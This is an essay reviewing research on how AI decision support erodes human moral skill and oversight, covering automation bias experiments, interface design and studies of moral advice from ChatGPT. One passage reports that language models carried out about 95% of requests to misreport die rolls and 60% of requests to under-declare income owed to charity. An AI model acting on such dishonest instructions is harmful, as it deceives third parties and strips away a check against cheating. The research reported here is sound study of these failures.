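The word "deskilling" comes from the American writer Harry Braverman, who published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. A skilled machinist used to work out from a drawing how to cut a part. With automated machine tools, engineers could do that planning in an office, while the worker on the factory floor loaded the metal and watched.

*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) points out that Braverman did not think society as a whole was losing knowledge. More knowledge went into production than ever before, but it now belonged to managers and engineers. Workers became easier to replace and lost control over their work.

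Moral decisions could follow the same pattern. If the clinic follows its software's recommendations, much of the moral thinking shifts from the managers to whoever chose the weights. Vallor doubts that moral skill would transfer with it. A programmer can read about the ethics of war, but reading does not make anyone good at deciding when to shoot, and programmers get no practice at it.

The parallel with deskilling at work gives some grounds for optimism. Vallor admits that scholars largely stopped discussing deskilling because computers so often relieved people of filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. Vallor calls it "an empirical question" whether a given technology deskills its users.

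### Four losses on a hospital ward

"Deskilling" can refer to several different losses, which are easier to see in a single example. On a ward where many patients have dementia, an old man refuses his tablets. The nurse has to work out whether he is frightened, finds swallowing painful or simply means no. She can coax him, come back later or respect the refusal. Suppose the hospital installs software that recommends one of these responses after she enters a few facts.

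A nurse with twenty years' experience might be able to tell, from how a patient holds his mouth, whether he is refusing treatment out of fear or has made a settled decision. After three years of following a decision support system's recommendations, she might stop looking for such signs and guess wrong more often than she used to when the system goes down. Her skill would have declined, though she could probably recover it with a few weeks' practice.

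Her colleague who qualified last year has never made this decision without the software, so she has no earlier skill to recover. She may not realise what she is missing. The media ethicist Charles Ess makes a similar point about the society of *Brave New World*, where people don't suffer from being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what freedom was about. People who never acquire a skill also can't teach it to others. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) says that people usually learn a skill from a mentor, who also teaches them to value it. When the older nurses on the ward retire, nobody will be left to teach new nurses how to make this decision themselves or to value being able to.

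A nurse can also remain able to reason about ethical problems but stop noticing them. The software opens when she records a refusal, but not when a patient takes all his medication because he is afraid of the staff. If she comes to rely on the prompt as the sign of an ethical problem, she will miss the second case. Brian Patrick Green, who directs the technology ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, stresses this kind of failure because people have to notice a problem before they can solve it.

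Finally, a nurse may see that the recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. She may be in her first year and assume the software is more likely to be right, or the hospital may make her write a page of justification whenever she overrules it. She still has the skill but has lost the confidence or the authority to use it. Green thinks paternalistic technology makes people less confident and independent. This is the loss most like that of Braverman's machinists, and the hospital could reverse much of it by dropping the page of justification. But if nothing changes for long enough, she will also get out of practice.

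### If the machines judge well

Vallor and others see reasons to maintain human judgement even if the software is excellent. The most practical is that someone has to supervise the machines.

Vallor imagines a system that defends government networks and asks a human supervisor to approve each counter-attack. The supervisor should check that the response is proportionate and aimed at the right target. According to most theories of expertise, she could learn to do this only by making many such decisions herself, getting some wrong and having experts correct her. But in Vallor's scenario, people no longer make these decisions. Green similarly expects that few people will be able to spot the machines' mistakes.

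Some military systems give the operator only a fraction of a second to veto an action, and planners expect one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. With so little time, even a wise supervisor could only guess, so the problem in these examples is the speed of the systems as much as the loss of skill. Hovd also questions whether supervisors need the same experience as those they supervise. The US Congress oversees the armed forces, and its members don't have to be combat veterans to do so. But Congress can take months over an inquiry and call expert witnesses, who gained their expertise through practice.

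If the machine's answers are generally better than its supervisor's, her corrections will do more harm than good unless she can tell which of its answers are wrong.

Another reason to preserve human moral judgement is that new cases arise. Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team was hiding near the Afghan border with Pakistan in 2004. A girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats, spotting for Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war she counted as a combatant, so the team could lawfully have shot her, but nobody raised the possibility when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. The rule covered the case, yet shooting her would have been monstrous. An excellent machine might also have spared her, so the story supports the argument only if machines that are excellent on familiar cases remain unreliable on strange ones.

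People also have to revise the morality they share. Doctors once routinely kept cancer diagnoses from their patients, and software that learned from the best doctors of the time would have recommended doing the same. The practice changed because doctors and patients came to see particular cases differently and argued about them. Lara and Deckers had this in mind when they warned that obeying a machine leaves no room for dissent.

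Vallor also thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, as well as useful for the ends described above, and compares it to craftsmanship. Even if machines made all our furniture and pottery, many people would think it sad if no human could make a chair. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, contrast moral skill with map reading, which is worth having only while it helps people get where they want to go. They quote Vallor's warning that we would be "diminished as creatures" if we could not act justly without a machine's help.

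The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman take this argument furthest. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) explains that they ask what would be left to worry about if AI made fairer decisions than people do. They answer with Aristotle's view that a good human life consists largely in reasoning well. People build up practical wisdom through ordinary decisions, such as whom to hire, whether to approve a loan and how much to give to charity. An algorithm that takes over these decisions saves people work, but on this view that work is part of living well. Few modern philosophers would accept without argument Aristotle's belief that human beings have a function. Most of the worry remains, though, even if we claim only that people care about being able to judge for themselves as well as about good results.

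Eisikovits and Feldman use the example of Lois Forer, an American judge who gave an armed robber less than the minimum sentence. He had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and held up a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer had him work during the day and return to jail at night. A higher court made her impose the minimum, and she resigned. The case is a good example of how rules can remove judgement from a job without any computer, but Forer's own judgement remained sound even though she lost the authority to use it.

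People who suffer from bad decisions may find this argument self-indulgent. If software would treat the clinic's nurse more fairly than a tired manager would, she could reasonably object to being treated less fairly so that the manager can practise moral judgement. Vallor accepts that if automated weapons led to fewer civilian deaths, this would have to count in their favour. She suggests restricting automation in war to situations where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and letting soldiers keep exercising their judgement everywhere else.

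### Ferdman on other human capacities

Ferdman extends the argument beyond ethics. Setting physical capacities aside, she lists the capacities to know, to form relationships, to create and to exert one's will, and counts moral capacity among the social ones. She argues that losing any of these makes a life worse, because exercising them is a large part of a good life. Losing the ability to weave baskets is harmless on this view, because people can use the time for something else. Ferdman borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. The value of standing on top of Mount Everest comes from the climb, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses it.

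The will is especially important on the list because developing any other capacity takes effort, so a person who has lost the habit of effort will find it harder to regain the others. This would make deskilling partly self-reinforcing. Ferdman's point about mentors is another reason to think so, since people who have never been good at something tend not to see why it matters, and so won't miss it or teach it to anyone.

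Ferdman therefore thinks it is a mistake to tell individuals to try harder. Whether people develop a capacity depends on what their surroundings invite them to do. A library invites reading, for example, and a screen with a large green "accept" button invites acceptance. She calls surroundings that get in the way of practice "capacity-hostile". In her talk abstract *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, she allows that automating repetitive tasks may do no harm to skills, and locates the danger in tools that remove practice, challenge and discernment. This seems a sensible way to sort tools, although the same tool can affect users differently. A recommendation about the tablets may remove a repetitive task for the nurse with twenty years' experience, but it deprives her new colleague of a chance to learn.

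Technology has always eroded moral judgement to some extent. *Technology and the Virtues*, a review of Vallor's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds that she sometimes overemphasises what is new. Steering a canoe by the stars and flying on a commercial airline call for courage in very different ways, and the move from farms to factories also changed people's characters. People kept at least some of their moral skill through those changes. Defenders of the erosion argument therefore have to explain why AI is different. Their best answer is probably that AI can take over moral decisions themselves, while earlier machines took over the work around them.

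### Software that builds moral skill

Vallor accepts that technology could also support moral skill. Instead of machines that decide about lethal force, she suggests systems that give soldiers more information about the morally important features of a battlefield. Others could show soldiers how well their pattern of decisions matches the standards of honour and restraint they are supposed to uphold. Similar software in the clinic might show the manager that she reported five of the last six receptionists who looked at a file and none of the nurses. She would otherwise never get this feedback, and she would still decide what to do about it. Vallor doubts that anyone will build such systems until military leaders and designers agree that moral skill is worth preserving.

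People can also learn from a machine's example. Landes and colleagues cite research which found that professional Go players improved after watching how AI plays the game. But Go has a winner, so the players could see which new ideas worked.

Yang is more optimistic than Vallor. Yang imagines artificial moral agents that choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations without human intervention. Such a machine might deliberate well enough to count as controlling its actions. But without feelings such as fear, pity and shame, it could not grasp what is at stake, so nobody could sensibly hold it responsible. Punishing it would be like kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and hurt someone. People would therefore remain responsible for acting on its advice, which gives them a strong reason to examine the advice instead of deferring to it.

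Yang thinks that this examination would develop practical wisdom in two ways. A hospital committee that allocates organs could use the machine to compile records, estimate survival and find precedents, and spend its own time on how to weigh length of life against quality of life. Whenever its conclusion differed from the machine's, the committee would learn by correcting its own reasoning or by finding the flaw in the machine's.

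Yang also argues that machines are not reliable enough to decide alone. If errors are independent and one error makes the whole chain wrong, a system that gets 95% of single judgements right would get a chain of five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a chain of ten less than 60%. A person with the same accuracy would do no better, so the calculation is a reason to check long chains of reasoning, whether a person or a machine produced them.

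The weak point is the assumption that people who are responsible for a decision will pay attention to it. People sign contracts they have not read, although they know that the signature binds them. Yang discusses a version of this problem from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, in which tired people know that a walk would do them good but watch television instead. Yang replies that more is at stake in moral decisions. Higher stakes should make people more attentive, but responsibility can also make them less so. A manager who fears blame may decide that following the recommendation is safest, because "the software advised it" is easier to defend than a personal judgement.

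Yang also concedes that the simple tasks may be where people learn to handle the difficult ones. He would keep children from relying too much on machines and trust adults, whose capacities have already developed. But the newly qualified nurse is an adult and still a beginner at moral judgement. Green's comparison with pilots raises the same difficulty. Airlines, Green says, use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and leave take-off and landing to the pilots, so that they stay good at what takes the most skill. That works because every flight includes a landing, whereas a clinic manager may get a case as hard as the nurse's once a year. If software handles everything easier, that one case is all the practice she will have.

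### Hovd's objection

Hovd accepts that deskilling is a real danger but thinks Vallor is wrong about where it occurs. Hovd finds it implausible that soldiers can acquire military virtue only in war, since it would then have to be a separate kind of virtue with little connection to ordinary courage or loyalty. Most soldiers see too little combat for it to form their character, so they must bring most of their character with them. A separate military virtue would also leave civilians with no standing to judge the military.

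Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. When Thompson realised what was happening, he landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. He had grown up in Georgia in a strict family that denounced the racism around them, and had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that someone like him could supervise autonomous weapons well without having learned right from wrong on a battlefield.

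This is a strong reply to an argument about soldiers alone. It is weaker against Eisikovits and Feldman, because it assumes that people will keep practising moral judgement in ordinary life. If they also ask a chatbot how to treat their parents, friends and staff, the army may find fewer recruits like Thompson.

Hovd thinks the institution is more likely to be deskilled. He compares this to basketball, where tall players became less dominant after the American professional league widened the lane under the basket in 1951 and again in 1964. Their bodies and abilities had not changed, but they were now worse at the game. New technology can likewise make an organisation worse at ethics even if the organisation itself has not changed. Drones made air strikes cheap and safe for the side that used them. The US government defended its strikes by arguing that drones were not in themselves illegal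 and that it had killed enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this ignores scale. Many strikes that are each defensible can together leave a whole population living in fear of attack from the air, and no single operator can see this effect. He therefore expects deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

The clinic could run into a small version of this. If software flags a hundred log entries a week where someone used to notice one a month, each report may be justified, but together they may make staff afraid to open a file in an emergency. A manager who judged every case wisely could still miss the effect of the reports as a whole.

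Hovd also thinks that moving ethical knowledge from professionals' heads into procedures and technology is mostly harmless, as long as the institution keeps it. That is reasonable for much of what a clinic does, since a good privacy policy saves everyone from having to work out the right answer each time. But procedures go out of date, and someone has to notice when they do. Institutions can also fail completely, as at My Lai, where one man's character stopped some of the killing.

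### What would refute the argument

The first premise is mostly a matter of definition, and no experiment could settle whether moral skill is valuable in itself. The other steps are claims about what happens to people, so evidence could count against them.

The second premise would be doubtful if people could become good at moral decisions without making many. Vallor doubts that simulators are rich or serious enough to build real virtue. If nurses who had trained on simulated refusals handled their first real ones as well as experienced colleagues, she would be wrong, and hospitals could automate much more without nurses losing the skill.

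A researcher could check the third premise mainly by counting how many moral decisions the nurses think through in a month, before and after the ward starts using the software. The number might go up, because nurses who spend less time on paperwork spend more time with patients.

Less practice would erode moral judgement only if nothing else, such as feedback from the software or decisions outside work, made up for it. The most direct test would be to train two groups of new nurses for a few years, one with the software's recommendations and one without, and then give both the same unfamiliar cases with the software switched off. If both groups did equally well, the argument would fail for that ward and that software. The researchers could plant problems in the case notes and count how many each group noticed, and include some cases on which almost everyone agrees. They could also ask the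 nurses how willing they would be to overrule a recommendation, which would help distinguish a loss of confidence from a loss of skill.

A study like this would take years, and a shorter one would mostly detect the decline of skills people already had. A failure to acquire those skills might not become visible until the last people who had learned without the software retired. This makes the argument hard to disprove, so defenders who dismiss every reassuring result as premature should say how long a study would have to run before they accepted its findings.

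## What designers assume about users and how it shapes the interface

How much practice the nurses on such a ward get depends partly on the software they use. Its designer may have pictured the user as someone who makes mistakes, a customer with no time, or someone who can think a problem through. Each description fits most people on some days, but they lead to very different software.

Suppose the clinic asks three companies for a system to help the manager with log entries like the nurse's. The first company has heard about tired managers who protect their favourites. Its screen opens with "Report this breach" in a red box, and the software sends the report after an hour unless the manager cancels it and types a reason. The second has interviewed managers who complained about paperwork, so its screen shows one sentence of advice above a "Send report" button. The third thinks managers can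 decide well if they have the right material. Its screen starts with the log entry, the nurse's explanation and last year's decision about the receptionist. It then shows the arguments for reporting and for a warning side by side, followed by a question about what the neighbour would want to know.

| | User as a source of error | User as a busy customer | User as a reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The report goes out unless the manager stops it | One click accepts the answer | Nothing happens until the manager writes a decision |
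| Order of information | Recommendation first, evidence behind a link | Recommendation only, reasons on request | Evidence first, then the case for each option |
| Time | One hour to object | No limit, but five seconds are enough | No limit, and probably half an hour |

EthXpert belongs in the last column because it recommends nothing and never signals that an analysis is complete. Even in such a system, the default is not neutral, because if the manager makes no decision, the nurse keeps her job and the neighbour never finds out.

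### Whose choices the screen contains

Designers may not notice that they are making assumptions like these. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, use the example of software that plans delivery routes. An analyst who has to find the "best" route will usually look for the shortest or quickest one, because those are the standard problems in the field, and will rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch.

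A planner who draws up a driver's route by hand has the same aim as routing software but cannot find the optimum, which leaves slack that the driver can use to rest. Good software removes that slack and makes the driver's day harder, though perhaps nobody decided that it should. Bellenguez and colleagues therefore ask whether the client wanted the extra productivity, or whether it was an unnoticed result of the quantity the analyst chose to minimise. In another of their examples, workers rejected an optimised bonus scheme because the analysts had considered only money. A scheme that gave the bonus as free time satisfied everyone.

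Analysts also tend to see the problems they already know how to solve. An analyst who usually builds classifiers might treat the nurse's case as sorting breaches into serious and minor, and never think of a screen with questions about the neighbour.

Bellenguez and colleagues think that analysts can only set general rules in advance, while the people who use the software know the exceptions. Each side may then leave responsibility to the other. The software company may assume that the manager will remember the housebound patient, while the manager assumes that the software already accounts for everything important.

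*Incorporating an ethical perspective into problem formulation* (Courtney, Chae and colleagues, 2005) argues that designers impose order on other people's behaviour, and proposes a procedure for dealing with this. Designers consider how much is morally at stake in a problem and take steps to avoid a "Type III error", which means solving the wrong problem. In a survey of managers, 40% felt that their organisations followed the procedure reasonably well and 23% felt that they did not, a result the paper calls somewhat encouraging. But the managers were judging their own organisations, and the people on whom those organisations' systems imposed order might have answered differently.

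### The Vincennes and the Patriot

These choices can have serious consequences in military systems. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, begins with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. Investigators found no fault in the hardware or software. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so during combat they had to subtract successive readings in their heads or on paper.

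During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system carried out the computer's solution unless its operators vetoed it within ten seconds. The operators lacked training in working this way, and their displays were confusing and often wrong.

Cummings treats both cases as failures to design for human beings. The Patriot's designers left the operator too little time to do anything except trust the machine. The Vincennes's designers instead expected the crew to work out the answer themselves, on a screen that made this needlessly difficult. Another line of code to calculate the rate of climb would have helped them. Designers who see users as reasoners can therefore still fail them badly by leaving them work that the machine should do.

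In the 2026 war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is too early to blame an interface for the deaths.

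Cummings distinguishes efficient systems, which produce decisions quickly and with little work, from effective ones, which produce good decisions. Full automation can be both when the task is rigid and the system rarely fails. When conditions keep changing, the algorithm may lack a fact that the decision depends on, and it will then produce bad decisions quickly and with little work. Cummings recommends less automation in such settings. Operators will have more to do, but they will also know more about what is going on.

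This advice is plausible, though partly untested. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes it as an assumption that a medium degree of automation gives the best balance, providing most of the benefit while the person still follows events.

### The moral buffer

Cummings also thinks that an interface can change how responsible people feel. An interface or an automated recommendation can act as what she calls a moral buffer, letting people distance themselves morally from their actions. Part of the distance is physical. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused to go on when they could see the victim, but only 35% when he was elsewhere. An officer who redirects a missile from 1,000 miles away sees even less of the victim than those participants did.

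The distance can also come from treating the computer as the one who decides. Cummings' example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its predictions are good for groups of patients but less so for individuals, and its designers recommended it only for consultation. But overworked staff may come to rely on a system that is usually right, until they follow its score by default. A doctor could then say that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

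Small details might contribute as well. Cummings found a missile-strike planning tool whose help function was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings argues that even if the dog is meant to reduce stress, making the planning of deaths more fun is the wrong way to do it.

The moral buffer is a hypothesis, and the evidence in the 2006 paper is indirect. Milgram varied participants' distance from the victim, not the interface, and nobody tested whether planners made worse decisions with the dog in the interface than without it. In one small study that Cummings cites, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. The study shows how people assign blame, but not whether this changes how they act. Better evidence came later, from experiments on cheating.

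### The experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is a simpler failure, in which people accept the computer's output without looking for evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka published the best-known experiment on it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6.

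| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made the students much less vigilant. They missed 41% of the events that it did not announce, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. The students with the aid still did better overall, though accounts of the experiment often omit this. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about a fifth of all events. This rough estimate assumes that students would trust a worse aid just as much and that every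 event matters equally, and neither assumption would be safe in a real cockpit.

Cummings writes that 39 of the 40 students with the aid almost always followed its wrong instructions. Skitka's report gives less extreme figures. Of its 39 students, 38 followed a wrong instruction at least once, but only nine followed all six. On average, the students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, a figure that also appears in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

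Professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. When the warning system falsely reported an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Yet they knew the right procedure. Aviation Today reports that they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

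People could make this mistake because they never look at the other instruments, or because they look and trust the computer more. Skitka tested this with 70 students and a written scenario. After a bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. Each time, the students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to turn off. They generally went with the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, they favoured neither on average. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

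This suggests that people mostly fail to look, so the order and prominence of information matter a great deal. The manager is more likely to skip the log entry if it is hidden behind a link. Giving the evidence as much space as the recommendation might prevent much of the problem. However, the students with the written scenario could compare two percentages without having to operate a joystick or work against a clock. The clinic manager also has no perfectly reliable gauge of what the neighbour is owed.

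### Reminders and accountability

Skitka tested whether reminders help when people fail to check an automated aid's instructions. The 144 students in the study worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, some had been told in training that they must check the instructions, and others had learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a difference, and telling students that they must check had no reliable effect. Students who had learned about the bias did follow fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of 6 compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. But none of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them. This is discouraging for designers who hope that adding "Please use your own judgement" to a screen that gives answers will make users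 think for themselves.

Holding people accountable for their decisions worked better, at least with some of them. In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required participants to justify their strategies and results on simulated flights. According to Cummings, these participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students whom the researchers held accountable.

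The effect of accountability is less clear for professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, but that their own sense of accountability mattered. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

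Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can do little to increase the feeling. Or conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so telling a careless person that they are accountable might change nothing. Both explanations fit the first experiment, in which students who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

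What people have to answer for also matters. The red-box screen requires the manager to type a reason for cancelling a report but not for letting it go out, so the manager is accountable only for disagreeing with the software.

### How the interface can invite cheating

The tasks in the automation bias experiments had correct answers, and the students had no reason to want the wrong ones. Moral decisions, by contrast, often involve temptation. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people can give in to temptation by delegating to a machine.

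Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so a false report of six paid up to five cents more than the truth. One group made their own reports. Three other groups had a machine report for them and differed only in how they instructed it.

| Interface | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | about 95% |
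| Rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples, with honest reports, some inflated ones or all sixes | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

These figures come from a study with 597 participants. A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

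Köbis and colleagues explain this by how much each interface lets people leave unstated. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly miss that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine without ever mentioning a lie.

The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that the machines reported, so the way of counting does not explain the whole effect. If people did not realise that a middle setting meant lying, the dial was a bad interface for that reason too.

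The effect does not seem to come from using a machine in itself. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from an AI model than from a human agent. A tax experiment, in which under-reporting income reduced a payment to the Red Cross, found only a small difference. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human agent to declare 85%.

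Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, the newest from 2024, carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not fix the problem with the dial, because the dial controlled a simple algorithm and the participants had already made their dishonest choice.

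This is the closest thing to a test of Cummings' moral buffer, though the stakes were a few cents. If the clinic's software had a slider from "strict" to "supportive of staff", a manager who likes the nurse could move it two notches and get a recommendation to keep the matter informal. If the manager had to type "do not tell the neighbour" instead, they would be more likely to notice what they were deciding.

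Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They also suggest always offering people the option of doing the task themselves, perhaps as the default. In the experiments with written instructions, about 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

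*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) proposes changes that would help people keep control over decisions in their own field. The aim is for users to remain competent and to notice if the software is changing their values. The proposals go beyond explaining the software's output because, in the studies the paper cites, current explanation techniques did not help users reject wrong answers or accept right ones more often.

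One proposal is to warn users when the software is likely to fail. The software could flag a case that differs greatly from its training data, or point to a fact that it cannot take into account. NarxCare, which American doctors use to assess whether a patient might be addicted to opioids, bases its score on all the patient's medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet wrote the prescription would give the doctor a good reason to disregard the score.

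Designers can also give people and machines separate tasks, so that people are not left to correct a machine that rarely fails. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged possible cancer, the patient had more tests. This saved work and found more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising as before. It works because a false alarm leads to another test. If the clinic reported everyone flagged by either the manager or the software, somebody could lose their job over a false alarm.

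When people and software have to work on the same task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that users regularly do it without help, just as pilots and doctors already have to keep up their skills. They also recommend "positive friction", or deliberate interruptions that make users reflect. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. The writers moved towards the assistant's view, and only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when it did not. Pausing to ask the writers "Is this what you think?" might have helped.

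The paper doesn't estimate how much these measures would slow people down, but invented numbers for the clinic give a rough idea. Suppose the software flags 100 log entries a week, and the manager takes 2 minutes to check a recommendation and 10 minutes to decide without one. Checking all 100 recommendations would take 200 minutes.

- If warnings make the manager think through five entries from scratch, the total is 240 minutes.
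- If the software withholds its recommendation on every tenth entry for practice, the total is 280 minutes.
- If a question delays each decision by 30 seconds, the total is 250 minutes.
- If the manager judges every entry independently, the total is 1,000 minutes, or more than two working days.

Separate tasks saved time in the screening study only because the software replaced a second radiologist. The clinic has no second manager to replace.

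A pause on every decision may also be the least worthwhile of these. It takes more time than the warnings, and people soon learn to click through a question that appears a hundred times a week, much as the students ignored the word "Verify". The manager can learn something about five unusual cases from a warning that appears five times a week, but only if the software recognises which cases are unusual, and it may not be able to tell from the log. Buijsman and colleagues write that warnings and friction still need testing, and that they know of no results on whether AI-specific training would help users recognise failures.

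### Whether the assumptions come true

An interface built on an assumption about users could make that assumption true. For example, a designer who thinks that managers are careless might give them a recommendation and little time to object. The managers then stop reading the evidence, since the software has usually dealt with it. If they have accepted 98% of the recommendations after a year, most within seconds, the designer may conclude that they contribute nothing and have the next version file the reports by itself.

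There is good evidence that a design can make users behave the way its designers assumed they would. In a single session, students with the monitoring aid missed far more events than similar students without it. People who would probably have reported their own rolls honestly cheated when they used the dial. Buijsman and colleagues describe similar effects among drivers. The more drivers trust a self-driving car, the more slowly they react. Drivers whose car only nudges the steering wheel and the pedal, so that they still have to drive, show no such delay. Consultants who received a first draft from a language model may have looked efficient to their manager, but in one study they solved problems 23% less well than those who did the writing themselves.

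There is less evidence that treating users as reasoners makes them reason. Telling students they must check the aid did not reliably work, and explaining automation bias to them worked only in part. It may be easier to make people passive than to make them active again. The results from the written scenario with the two engines are more encouraging, because those students used the evidence sensibly once they saw it.

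The organisation around the software also matters, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats it as a separate level alongside users and technical design. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that accepting the output can be rational for people who are short of time and have targets to meet. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licence, so even if nearly all doctors follow its advice, this doesn't show that they agree with it.

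None of this research examines whether designers who see passive users go on to automate more. It seems likely, but confirming it would require following a product through several versions and finding out why its designers changed it. Usage records are also ambiguous, since a 98% acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody reads them.

Medical predictions have a similar problem. If doctors withdraw life support because of a hopeless score, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct, whether or not the patient would otherwise have survived. The clinic could at least test its own software by mixing deliberately bad recommendations into the manager's work and counting how many the manager catches. It would have to use old cases, since missing a bad recommendation in a current case could lead to someone losing their job.

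## How far people follow a machine's moral advice

Mixing bad recommendations into the manager's work is a useful test only if everyone agrees which ones are bad, and in a case like the nurse's they do not. Researchers who study moral advice therefore usually give opposite advice to similar groups of people and measure how much the groups' judgements differ.

### Advice with and without an argument

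*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) follows up an experiment that the same researchers published in 2023. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed these answers to people who then judged the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Of those who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice in favour, and 25% after reading advice against. When the researchers attributed the same text to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

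Later versions of ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and declined to take a side, so they no longer gave inconsistent advice. In a follow-up study in May 2023, the researchers examined why people had followed the earlier advice. An obvious possibility was that ChatGPT gives arguments. The researchers took two of the old answers, one on each side of the dilemma, and showed some participants only the recommendation, without the argument. The final sample had 1,269 people.

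| Source and form of the advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

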